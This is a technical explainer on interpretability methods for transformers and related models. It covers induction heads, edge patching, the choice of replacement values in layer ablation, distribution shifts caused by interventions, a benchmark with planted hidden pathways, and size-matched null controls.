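Csordás and colleagues say the bright spots may indicate mechanisms such as induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes these as attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, beginning with the tokens "D" and "urs", an induction head at a new "D" attends to the earlier "urs" and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

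This takes two heads in different layers, because the stream at "urs" does not initially record that "D" came before it. A head in an earlier layer writes this information there. The induction head then uses it in the key at "urs", where it matches the query from the new "D". Olsson and colleagues note that models with only one layer do not form induction heads.

A pair of layers that works like this should produce a bright spot in the local test for later tokens. Removing the earlier layer's contribution at "urs" removes the match from the key, so the later layer attends elsewhere when it processes the new "D". Induction heads are therefore a good example of direct use that the test can detect. But many other connections between tokens would also produce a bright spot, and Csordás and colleagues do not identify the heads responsible for the bright spots they found.

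The test can also miss induction heads. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of a second mechanism in GPT-2. At the new "D", an earlier head attends to the old "D" and copies that token's position into the stream at the new one. The induction head uses this position in its query, shifts it forward by one token and attends to "urs". Because the earlier head writes at the later token, an experiment that removes contributions only at earlier tokens leaves its output intact and produces no bright spot for this connection. The test on all tokens could still detect it.

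A researcher can test whether a bright pair contains an induction head by running the model on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on such sequences, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token it attends to. The tokens are random because in ordinary text a head could guess a plausible continuation without using the repetition.

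In a replication published with their paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the attention of the two heads in small two-layer models with idealised versions. For the earlier head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost when the head was removed. For the induction head, a simple rule that attended to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and a rule for longer matches added another 10%. These results support a specific account of what each head does, which a bright spot alone cannot do.

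Csordás and colleagues do not think such mechanisms count against their broader argument about depth. They say the known mechanisms, including induction heads, combine low-level operations into a higher-level one. They know of no evidence that a model uses the same high-level mechanism sometimes to produce its output directly and sometimes to supply input to another high-level mechanism. Layers can therefore use earlier layers' output directly without composing the results of a long chain of reasoning.

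### Holding attention patterns at their normal values

The source layer can affect a head in the reader layer by changing the head's values, or by changing its queries and keys, which determine its attention pattern (the weights it gives to each position). To separate these routes, a researcher can record the attention patterns in a normal run and reuse them in the ablated run. Because the patterns are fixed, any change in the head's output must come through the values.

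Olsson and colleagues introduced this method, which they call pattern-preserving ablation, to measure the importance of individual heads. The method is possible because a head uses separate weights to compute its pattern and its output. With the pattern frozen, the head's output is a linear function of the normalised stream. In a model with attention layers but no MLPs, removing a head this way is equivalent to subtracting every term involving that head from the model's output, apart from the effect of normalisation.

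For the local test, suppose a head in the reader layer gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1 to two earlier tokens whose values are 1 and 0, so it outputs 0.9. If removing the source's contribution changes only the keys, and the weights become 0.5 and 0.5, the output falls to 0.5 and the local disturbance is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the weights at 0.9 and 0.1, so the disturbance is 0. If the source instead supplied the value of 1 and did not affect the keys, removing it would reduce the output to 0, and the disturbance would be 1 with or without the frozen pattern.

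A low result with frozen attention patterns therefore rules out only the route through the values. This is a serious limitation for induction heads of the first kind, in which the earlier layer affects the key at "urs" while the value comes mainly from the token itself. Freezing the pattern would remove most of the connection the researcher is looking for. Running the test both with and without frozen patterns is better, since the comparison shows whether the source affects where the reader layer attends or what it copies.

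A high value with frozen patterns does not prove reuse either. In small models without MLPs, Olsson and colleagues found that removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, the improvement in prediction as the context grows. They consider this strong evidence that the heads are responsible, but they call the evidence for small models with MLPs only suggestive. One reason is that removing a head may shift an MLP's inputs enough to "break" some of its neurons, even if the head had no meaningful role in what those neurons compute. The same can happen inside a reader layer, because its MLP recomputes its output from the changed attention output.

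Freezing the pattern can also create a mismatch like the one in the eraser example. The model keeps using attention weights that it computed from keys and queries containing c_s, even after c_s has been removed.

### Patching a single edge between components

A local disturbance between two layers may come from one head or from many components acting together. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish interventions by how much of the model they affect. Node patching replaces a component's output for everything downstream, as layer skipping does, while edge patching replaces it only in the input to one chosen destination. The local test is therefore edge patching with whole layers as the components and zero as the replacement.

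Edge patching can also test connections between individual heads and MLPs, and can treat a head's query, key and value as separate inputs. To test an induction mechanism, a researcher could take the stream that feeds the induction head's key at "urs" and replace the earlier head's output with its output on a prompt where a different token comes before "urs". The queries, the values and all other components keep their normal inputs. If the induction head stops attending to "urs", the earlier head affects it through the key. The ordinary local test would show only that something in one layer affects something in the other.

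Even the smallest GPT-2 model has 31,746 possible edges between components in different layers. It has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP, so a source layer has 13 components and a reader layer has 37 inputs (three for each head and one for the MLP). This gives 481 edges for each of the 66 pairs of layers. Testing edges one at a time can miss a connection that runs through several of them in parallel, because each may have little effect on its own.

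Even an edge between two specific heads combines effects at different token positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) criticise existing automated methods for treating a component as equally relevant at every position, which limits how well they can find interactions between positions. In the local test, a researcher can subtract c_s at one token and measure the change at another. A prompt of 150 tokens has 11,325 such pairs, counting each token with itself, so a hypothesis about which tokens matter helps. For the prompt "a=1+4, c=a+2, c=", the obvious choice is to remove the early layer's contribution at the "4" and measure the later layer's response at the "2".

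The choice of intervention can also change the conclusion. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task, and found that no two used the same method. In one well-known case, researchers specified a circuit in GPT-2 by its edges but tested it by ablating whole nodes. Miller and colleagues found that scores for how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour were highly sensitive to such choices. A claim about a direct connection should therefore specify the source component, the destination input, the token positions and the replacement value.

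Edge patching can show that head B uses what head A wrote, but not whether A computed that information or copied it from an earlier layer. To find out, a researcher has to trace the path further back. Miller and colleagues describe branch patching, which isolates complete paths from the model's input to its output. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing all of them is often impractical.

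## Choosing what to put in place of the removed layer

A researcher who removes a layer has to replace its output with something, even if only a vector of zeros. Later layers respond to the replacement as well as to the loss of the original output, so two ways of removing the same layer can affect them very differently.

### Skipping a layer is zero ablation

In a normal run, layer s adds c_s to the stream. In an ablated run, it adds some replacement vector r instead:

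```
normal run:    h_(s+1) = h_s + c_s
ablated run:   h_(s+1) = h_s + r
```

Skipping the layer passes h_s on unchanged, which is the same as setting r to 0, so it is zero ablation of the layer's contribution. Since c_s is the sum of what the attention and the MLP add, both have to be zero. If the researcher zeroes only the attention output, the MLP still computes something new from an input it does not normally receive.

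The local test follows the same scheme, with the reader layer receiving h_l − c_s + r, where r was 0 in the experiments described earlier.

Zeroing the stream is much more drastic than skipping the layer. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) when it enters layer s, and the layer adds (1, −2), giving (4, 2). Skipping the layer leaves (3, 4), while zeroing the stream leaves (0, 0), which also deletes the embedding and everything that earlier layers added. If the researcher does this at every token position, no information about the prompt gets past layer s, and the later layers compute the same thing on every prompt of the same length. Their disturbances would be large regardless of what layer s had added.

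Papers do not always make clear which operation the researchers performed. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, studied how three models separate the meanings of words such as "bank". They describe one experiment as zeroing "individual layer residual stream activations", which could mean zeroing either the layer's contribution or the whole stream. They left the first few layers intact to avoid disrupting information from the embedding, but this works only if they zeroed the layer's contribution, because zeroing the whole stream at a later layer deletes the embedding anyway. Writing out the ablated update, as above, avoids the ambiguity.

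### What each replacement keeps and destroys

Besides zero, researchers commonly use the layer's average contribution over a dataset (mean ablation) or its contribution on another prompt drawn at random (resample ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds another option, the constant vector that does the least damage to the model's output.

| Ablation | Replacement r | What it keeps | What it destroys | Question it answers |
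|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing that the layer wrote | Content specific to the prompt, and anything the layer writes on every prompt | What changes if the layer adds nothing? |
| Mean | Average of c_s over a dataset | The part common to all prompts | Content specific to the prompt, and the typical size of a single contribution | What changes if the layer always adds its average? |
| Resample | c_s from another prompt | The common part and the typical size | This prompt's content, and its fit with the rest of the stream | What changes if the layer adds what it wrote for a different prompt? |
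| Optimal | The least damaging constant | Whatever one fixed vector can supply | Content specific to the prompt | How well could the model do if the layer always added the same vector? |

Miller and colleagues note that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset, so the dataset determines which information remains. An average over maths problems keeps the information that identifies a text as a maths problem, while an average over general text loses most of it.

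The results can differ widely, as a small example shows, again without normalisation. Layer s writes 6 if the subject of a sentence is plural and 4 if it is singular, and half the prompts are of each kind. The reader layer adds whatever it receives from s, so on a plural prompt it normally adds 6. Under zero ablation it adds 0, a disturbance of 1. Under mean ablation it adds 5, a disturbance of 0.17. Under resample ablation it adds 4 or 6, depending on the other prompt, a disturbance of 0.33 or 0. Most of the disturbance under zero ablation comes from removing the 5 that layer s writes on average, which carries no information about whether the subject is plural.

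Mean ablation can also mislead, by making a layer appear to use information it ignores. Suppose layer s writes 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the reader layer adds the square of what it receives. The reader then adds 1 on every prompt, so it ignores the distinction between singular and plural. But mean ablation replaces layer s's output with 0, a value it never writes. The reader then adds 0 instead of 1, a disturbance of 1, while resample ablation gives the correct disturbance of 0. Averaging can also shrink vectors, because contributions that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, the average of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71. Mean ablation can therefore change the size of what the layer adds, which matters when choosing a scrambled control to compare it with.

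Running several ablations is more informative than choosing one. If a reader layer changes a lot under zero ablation but little under mean or resample ablation, it mostly depends on what layer s adds on every prompt. A large change under mean ablation and a small one under resample ablation suggests that the average is an unusual value, as in the example with the square. A large change under resample ablation means that the reader responds to something that differs between prompts, which is necessary for reuse. However, the reader could also be reacting to a mismatch between the replacement and the rest of the stream.

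Prompts of different lengths complicate both mean ablation and resample ablation. For mean ablation, Li and Janson average over 20,000 samples separately for each token position, because a component's output may differ between the start and end of a text. At a position that only the longest prompt reaches, the average would be that prompt's own value, and the ablation would remove nothing. They avoid this by pooling all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt. The maths problems in the layer-skipping studies also vary in length, so mean ablation on them would need a similar rule. For resample ablation, Li and Janson take values from the same position in another prompt and pad that prompt on the left if it is too short. The replacement at a given token may therefore come from a different word.

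### Deleting information and supplying misleading information

A replacement can harm a model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt that later computation needs. Spoofing happens when the replacement supplies misleading information. The model may then process the prompt as if it were a different one. The replacement may also conflict with the rest of the model's state, so that later components produce incoherent results from a combination that never occurred in training.

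They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has only two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Normally it gives the right label a probability of 1. If an ablation only deleted the component's information, the model would ideally give each label a probability of 0.5. The loss, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), would then be log 2, or about 0.69. If the ablation instead gives the component the value it has on the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and the loss is infinite. The original information is missing in both cases, so the difference in loss is due to the replacement.

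Zero can be a misleading value too. If a layer writes 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, zero ablation leaves singular prompts unchanged and makes plural prompts look singular.

Spoofing inflates a measure of how much the model depends on the early layer, but it is useful evidence for a claim of reuse. In the example of "a=1+4, c=a+2, c=", suppose the early layer's contribution from a prompt with a sum of 15 replaces the 5, and the later layer then writes 17. The model has processed the prompt as if it were a different one, and the later layer's output matches the content it received. But D(s,l) measures only the size of the change, so it can't distinguish this orderly response from an incoherent one.

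Li and Janson also explain why an ablation can't be judged only by whether it puts the model in a state it has never been in. The value of any one component can nearly be determined from the values of the others, so almost any replacement creates a new combination. The new combination does no harm if later components treat the old and new values as equivalent. A replacement can also give later components false information about the prompt while leaving the model in a normal state, for example by making a plural prompt look singular.

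One remedy is to train the model so that zero means "no information". Dropout does this by setting randomly chosen values to zero during training. Zero ablation then measures deletion more accurately. But as Li and Janson point out, dropout also encourages a model to spread the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to find out what each one does. It also doesn't help with a model already trained without it.

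### Optimal ablation

To separate deletion from spoofing in an existing model, Li and Janson ask how well the model could have performed without the component. They consider only total ablations, in which the replacement does not depend on the prompt. These include zero, mean and resample ablation, but not adding random noise to the original value, because part of that value remains.

Optimal ablation looks for the best constant:

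```
g(a) = average over prompts of
       Loss(output with the component set to a, normal output)
a*   = the vector a for which g(a) is smallest
```

The loss gap of an ablation is the average loss it causes, measured against the model's own normal output. For optimal ablation this is g(a*), and no total ablation can have a smaller one:

1. A total ablation chooses its replacement without regard to the prompt. It uses either one fixed vector or a random draw.
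2. For any vector a that it might choose, the average loss over prompts is g(a).
3. Its loss gap is therefore an average of g(a) over the vectors it might choose.
4. An average can't be lower than the smallest value that g can take, which is g(a*).

If resample ablation drew equally often from three vectors that raised the loss by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its loss gap would be 0.5. Optimal ablation would have a gap of at most 0.2.

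There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent. The mean would be optimal if the rest of the model were linear and the loss were the squared change in its output. A transformer is far from linear, so the mean can be a poor choice.

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small. The prompts resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the gap under mean ablation, 17.7% of the gap under resample ablation and 11.1% of the gap under zero ablation. The optimal constant carries no information about the prompt, so they attribute the rest of each gap to spoofing. On that reading, about 89% of the damage from zeroing a typical component came from inserting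 the zero rather than from losing the component's information.

They also compared each method with a more careful replacement, which took the component's value from the same sentence with different names. This replacement keeps most of the context but needs a suitable second sentence for every prompt. Optimal ablation gave the ranking of components closest to the one from this replacement, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and only 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation also gave the largest effects, and together these results are a reason for caution about layer skipping. However, the comparison covers one task in a small model, and they ablated heads and MLPs instead of whole layers.

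The 89% figure needs two qualifications. First, some components may write a fixed vector that later layers need on every prompt. Zero ablation removes that vector and hurts the model, but a constant can restore it, so this method counts the damage as spoofing. Second, the optimal constant may trigger a mechanism that the model does not normally use for the task, which would make the component look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this possibility but think a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms that can perform a complex task.

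Optimal ablation minimises the loss at the model's output, not D(s,l). Suppose one constant gives an output loss of 0.1 and a disturbance of 0.9 in layer l, because a later layer cancels the change. Another constant gives a loss of 0.2 and a disturbance of 0.3. Optimal ablation selects the first, although the second disturbs layer l much less. A high D(s,l) under optimal ablation therefore does not show that every input-independent replacement would disturb layer l as much.

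A researcher who wants that guarantee could search for the constant that minimises the average disturbance of a given reader layer. The proof above still applies, because it only requires averaging some measure of damage over prompts. It does not cover the maximum over tokens that Csordás and colleagues report. The search would need a separate set of constants for each pair of layers, so it is most practical for a few pairs of particular interest.

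### When natural parts make an unnatural whole

An ablation causes a distribution shift when it puts the model in an internal state that ordinary inputs do not produce. Grant, Han and colleagues show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025) that this can happen even if ordinary inputs can produce each part of that state separately.

In an example from Grant and colleagues, the natural states of a model fill a disc of radius 1 in the plane. If the disc is centred on (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, √2 or about 1.41 from the centre. No mixture can be farther out, and many stay inside. But they prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes contain every mixture of their own points.

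Resample ablation of a layer mixes states in a similar way, since it adds one prompt's c_s to another prompt's h_s. If earlier layers set the first coordinate and layer s sets the second, this is exactly the disc example. Zero ablation can move the state much further from the natural states. If the disc were centred on (10, 10), setting the second coordinate to 0 would put the state at least 10 units from the centre, while replacing it with its mean of 10 would always keep the state inside the disc. Mean ablation is less safe if the natural states form a ring, because replacing a coordinate with its mean can then put the state in the empty middle.

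Grant and colleagues also measured shifts in Llama-based language models under three kinds of intervention. One added the average difference between two conditions to a state. Another replaced states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent each state with a few active features. The third was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions that encode a variable and swaps the values along them between prompts. All three made states differ from the natural ones by more than a natural baseline. The researchers say this does not in itself invalidate the methods or the claims based on them, since some shifts are harmless.

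### Harmless and pernicious shifts

A shift is harmless to a computation if it doesn't change the result. For example, if a layer's weights respond only to the first entry of its input, changing the input from (3, 4) to (3, 9) doesn't change what they compute. In general, a shift v is harmless to a matrix W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh for any input h. Grant and colleagues extend this to any function, including all the remaining layers of a model taken together.

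As they point out, this extension has a limitation for work on single layers. A shift may strongly affect an intermediate layer without changing the model's final output. Even if the output is unchanged, then, the ablation may still undermine a claim about reader layer l. Normalisation makes even fewer shifts harmless, because changing one entry of a vector also changes the others after rescaling. For example, changing (3, 4) to (3, 9) makes the rescaled first entry smaller.

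Grant and colleagues call a shift pernicious if it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive, and so misleads the researcher about how the model normally works. They give an example with a tiny network that receives four numbers, w, x, y and z. It has three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

```
unit 1 = max(0, 0.75w + 0.25x + 0.5z − 0.5)
unit 2 = max(0, x − 0.5)
unit 3 = max(0, w + x − y − z)
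```

The network adds the three outputs to get a score and assigns the input to class A if the score is above 0. Each class has two natural states. To turn class B into class A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State (w, x, y, z) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
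| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted states count as class A, but the first does so only because of unit 3, which is inactive on every natural state. That result is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A, even though it seems to confirm that the researcher has found the direction that separates the classes.

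Removing a layer's contribution could, in the same way, activate normally silent units in the reader layer's MLP. D(s,l) could then be large even if the reader layer does not reuse the removed layer's information.

Such effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class and an input representing context to their network. For some values of this input, the unnatural activity in unit 3 doesn't affect the expected answer, but for others it changes the answer to the third class. They recommend reporting how far an intervention shifts the model's states and repeating the intervention in different contexts. By this standard, the ten maths problems used in the layer-skipping studies cover a narrow range of contexts.

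### A benchmark with planted pathways

Grant and colleagues offer no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested candidate methods by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations.

Each planted unit responds to one direction in the input of a later MLP, and only above a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold above any value that occurs on the benchmark prompts. The units therefore output 0 on all these prompts and leave the model's behaviour unchanged, but an intervention can push the input past the threshold. In one version the units are new. In others they drive one or 64 existing neurons beyond the usual range. The hardest version spreads the effect over 128 neurons and keeps each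 within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

In one of the two tasks, the model must choose between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it must choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention succeeds if it changes the answer to the one for the paired prompt. Liu and Chen then switch off the planted pathways and repeat the intervention. If the answer still flips, the intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

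An altered state far from any natural one would be an obvious warning sign. Liu and Chen measured each altered state's distance to the nearest natural state and to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural states (local PCA). They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that the distance is larger for a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than for a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

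Among successful interventions, neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task. On the gender task they scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small push change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. The distances therefore can't be used to confirm that a successful intervention worked in the normal way. They can still help find, among all interventions, those in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers, where they scored between 0.53 and 0.84.

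A test further downstream did better. Liu and Chen recorded the range of each later MLP neuron's activation on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeated the intervention while holding every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the margin disappeared. This clamping test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 on every model when the pathways were visible as single neurons outside their ranges. The test's design partly guarantees this result, because clamping a new unit to its natural value of 0 is nearly the same as switching it off.

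The pathways that kept each neuron within its range are a more realistic challenge, and they lowered the scores on the three larger models to between 0.39 and 0.70. Moving the later activity towards nearby natural patterns before clamping raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but the score for Qwen2.5-7B on the gender task was only 0.48.

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways occur in real models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no reliance on neurons outside their ranges. At most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on such neurons. They also kept DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, so that its successes would be more suspicious. When they excluded only the main direction of variation and the direction ordinary DAS had found, none of its 2,232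 successes in Pythia-6.9B showed this reliance.

Unmodified Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the gender task depended on neurons outside their ranges. All of these cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm that the model used an abnormal mechanism. Successes that pass the check may also rely on a wrong mechanism. In the modified models, the check caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that did not.

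### Applying these findings to skipped layers

Grant and colleagues, and Liu and Chen, tested patching and learned interventions rather than layer skipping, so applying their results to skipping is an inference. The interventions in the benchmark change the state at one token and are meant to produce a particular answer. Skipping removes a whole layer's contribution, usually at every token, and has no target answer by which to judge success.

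Standard patching often inserts a state that the model produced on another prompt, so its good record in unmodified models is weak reassurance about replacing a contribution with zero. However, hidden pathways were a particular problem for interventions that researchers had optimised. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task with planted pathways visible in single neurons, 81% to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Skipping a layer involves no optimisation, but optimal ablation uses gradient descent to choose its constant, so it is worth checking whether it triggers an unused mechanism.

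A researcher can adapt the clamping test to D(s,l) by recording the normal range of every MLP neuron in the reader layer, skipping the source layer, and recomputing the reader with each neuron held within its range. If the disturbance falls from 0.9 to 0.3, most of it depended on neurons operating outside their usual range, and the original value is poor evidence of reuse. If it stays near 0.9, the reader may still be responding to an unnatural combination of normal values, the problem the clamping test detected least well in the benchmark. The test also leaves out the reader's attention heads, which can respond just as abnormally to a missing contribution.

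## Controlling for the size and position of the perturbation

Removing a layer shifts the residual stream, and later layers may respond to the size of that shift regardless of what the removed layer wrote. Perturbations also do more damage at some depths than at others. Before reading a large D(s,l) as a sign of reuse, a researcher needs to know how large it would be for a meaningless perturbation of the same size at the same place.

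### What D(s,l) contains to first order

The local test is the easiest case to analyse, because only the reader layer recomputes. Let F be the function that layer l applies to its input, so that c_l = F(h_l). If c_s is small, a straight-line approximation gives

```
F(h_l − c_s) ≈ c_l − J c_s

D(s,l) ≈ ‖J c_s‖ / ‖c_l‖  =  ‖c_s‖ · ‖J u‖ / ‖c_l‖
```

J is the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input, and u is c_s scaled to length 1. Because attention connects tokens, h_l and c_s here are the concatenated vectors of all tokens.

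D(s,l) therefore depends on the length of the removed vector, how sensitive the reader is to its direction, and how much the reader normally adds. Suppose a reader's output changes by 2 for each unit of input along one direction and by 0.1 along another, and its normal contribution has length 10. Removing a vector of length 3 along the sensitive direction gives a disturbance of 6/10 = 0.6, while removing one of the same length along the other direction gives 0.03. Doubling the length of the removed vector doubles either value, and so does halving the reader's normal contribution. For a given reader and token, the denominator is the same for every source layer, so comparing sources for one reader is safer than comparing readers.

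Normalisation makes J depend on the length of the stream. The derivative of h/‖h‖ is proportional to 1/‖h‖, so the effect depends on the length of c_s relative to the stream. Normalisation also cancels any part of c_s that points along the stream. For example, subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 4) leaves (2.4, 3.2), which normalises to the same vector. This cancellation is exact for the reader's attention and approximate for its MLP, which also receives the new attention output.

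Csordás and colleagues explain why relative size tends to fall with depth. In an untrained model, every attention and MLP part adds a vector of about the same length, because each receives a normalised input. The stream grows as these vectors accumulate, so later additions are proportionally smaller. Training could offset this by enlarging the later layers' weights, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages it. The decline is not smooth in Llama 3.1 70B, where the relative contributions were fairly steady before the drop around the middle mentioned earlier and rose again in the last few layers. If one layer adds 20% of the stream's length and another adds 4%, removing the first disturbs the layer directly above it five times as much, other things being equal. The weak influence of late layers may partly reflect their smaller relative contributions.

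For the propagated disturbance, the layers in between matter too:

```
change in the stream at layer l ≈ −(I + J_(l−1)) … (I + J_(s+1)) c_s
```

The identity matrix I represents the stream passing a layer unchanged, and J_k adds the response of layer k. The propagated disturbance is the length of this change after it is multiplied by the reader's own J, divided by ‖c_l‖. Two source layers that write vectors of equal size can therefore have very different effects if the layers above one of them amplify the change.

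### A large disturbance from normalisation alone

Suppose the stream entering a reader layer is (3, 4) and the source layer wrote the 4. The reader divides the stream by its length and outputs only the first coordinate. The length is 5, so the reader normally outputs 3/5 = 0.6. Without the source, the stream is (3, 0), the length is 3 and the output is 1.0. The disturbance is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, although the reader uses the source's coordinate only to compute the length. As in the earlier relay example, holding the length at its clean value reduces D(s,l) to 0. Dividing by the root mean square instead of the length would multiply every output by the same constant and leave D(s,l) unchanged.

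The first-order formula works quite well here. The derivative of the output with respect to the second coordinate is −(3 × 4)/5³ = −0.096, so removing the 4 should raise the output by 0.384. That gives a disturbance of 0.64, close to the true 0.67.

The formula fails if the source supplied nearly the whole stream. With a stream of (0.3, 4), removing the 4 raises the reader's output from 0.075 to 1.0, a disturbance of 12.4, while the formula gives 0.99. The formula can also fail when the removal switches MLP neurons on or off, or moves attention from one token to another, because derivatives taken at the normal stream do not describe how the model behaves after these changes.

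Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured this kind of error in Qwen3-32B. For 601 pairs of a multiple-choice question and a reworded version, they replaced the last token's state after layer 54 with the state from the reworded version. On average, this changed the margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival by 0.90. Estimating the change from the derivative at the original state gave an average error of 0.18, about a fifth of the effect. Averaging the derivative along the path between the two states reduced the error to 0.13.

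Layer 54 is only ten layers from the top. Hu and colleagues had earlier used derivatives halfway up the model to predict which rewordings would make it answer wrongly. Their score had an AUROC of 0.68, below the 0.87 from the model's original margin alone. Removing a whole layer is often a larger step than changing the wording, so the formula is more useful for explaining what affects D(s,l) than for calculating it.

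### Building a size-matched null

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) measures how much damage comes from the size and position of an ablation. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba, a mechanism that processes image patches in sequence while updating a running state. Kousar and Zia ablated only the attention or Mamba part of each block, which they call its mixer.

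Their method has five steps:

1. Average the mixer's output over 256 reference images, separately for each channel (each entry of the output vector).
2. Replace the mixer's output x with this average, x̄. This is mean ablation, and it adds the perturbation Δ = x̄ − x to the stream.
3. Restore the mixer's output and add Δ with its channels in a random order. The perturbation has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the mixer computed. Use the same order for every image and token.
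4. Repeat with other random orders, and also with a version that keeps the channels in place but flips the sign of a random half or so.
5. Subtract the accuracy lost under the scrambled perturbation from the accuracy lost under the real ablation. The difference is the content effect, C.

If Δ is (2, −1, 0), a shuffle might give (0, 2, −1) and a sign flip (−2, −1, 0). All three vectors have length 2.24. If the real ablation lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points and the shuffled perturbations lower it by 2 on average, C is +1. A negative C means the scrambled perturbations lowered accuracy more than the real ablation did.

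The sign flip is a weaker control because about half the channels keep their original values. Kousar and Zia used it to check the shuffle, which can put a large value into a channel that is normally small.

They also needed to show that C was close to zero, since a non-significant difference might only mean that the measurement was noisy. They used an equivalence test, in which C counts as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lies entirely within a chosen margin. They set the margin at ±0.10 points after a pilot and before the main runs, which used ten shuffles per mixer. Individual shuffles of the same mixer differed from one another by about that much.

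### Single mixers in MambaVision

Kousar and Zia tested each mixer on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. In MambaVision-T, the smallest of the three models, removing one mixer lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 points. The shuffled perturbations lowered it by nearly as much. Averaged over the 12 mixers, the 90% interval for C ran from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well inside the margin, and the sign-flip version gave a similar result. The two larger models also passed the test.

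Removing one mixer lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, more than removing any other, but shuffled perturbations at the same place lowered it by 1.29 points on average. The mixer's rank therefore gives no information about what it computes. Removing it caused the largest perturbation relative to the stream, at a depth where accuracy is sensitive to any perturbation. Position mattered even when perturbations were the same size. Perturbations of about 19% of the stream's length lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at one attention mixer and 0.08 at one Mamba mixer. Within each stage of the model, all Mamba mixers come before all attention mixers, so the greater sensitivity could be due to either attention or depth.

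To check that the test could detect a content effect, Kousar and Zia ran it on two image models that use only attention. Removing one layer of DeiT-Small lowered performance by 9.7 points, while the shuffled version lowered it by 5.4, a content effect of 4.2 points. The largest content effect in Swin-T was 1.0 point.

| Model | Average damage from one ablation (points) | Largest C where the real ablation was worse | Largest C where the scrambled one was worse | Content share |
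|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +1.01 | −1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | +4.22 | −8.75 | 0.91 |

The content share is the typical size of C divided by the typical damage, with a correction for noise. The near-zero C in MambaVision-T has to be interpreted relative to the damage, because an ablation that does only 0.1 points of damage can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. In proportion to the damage, content mattered about as much in MambaVision-T as in Swin-T. Effects of opposite sign can also cancel when C is averaged over a model. In Swin-T the average was only +0.07, even though eight of the twelve blocks had significant content effects.

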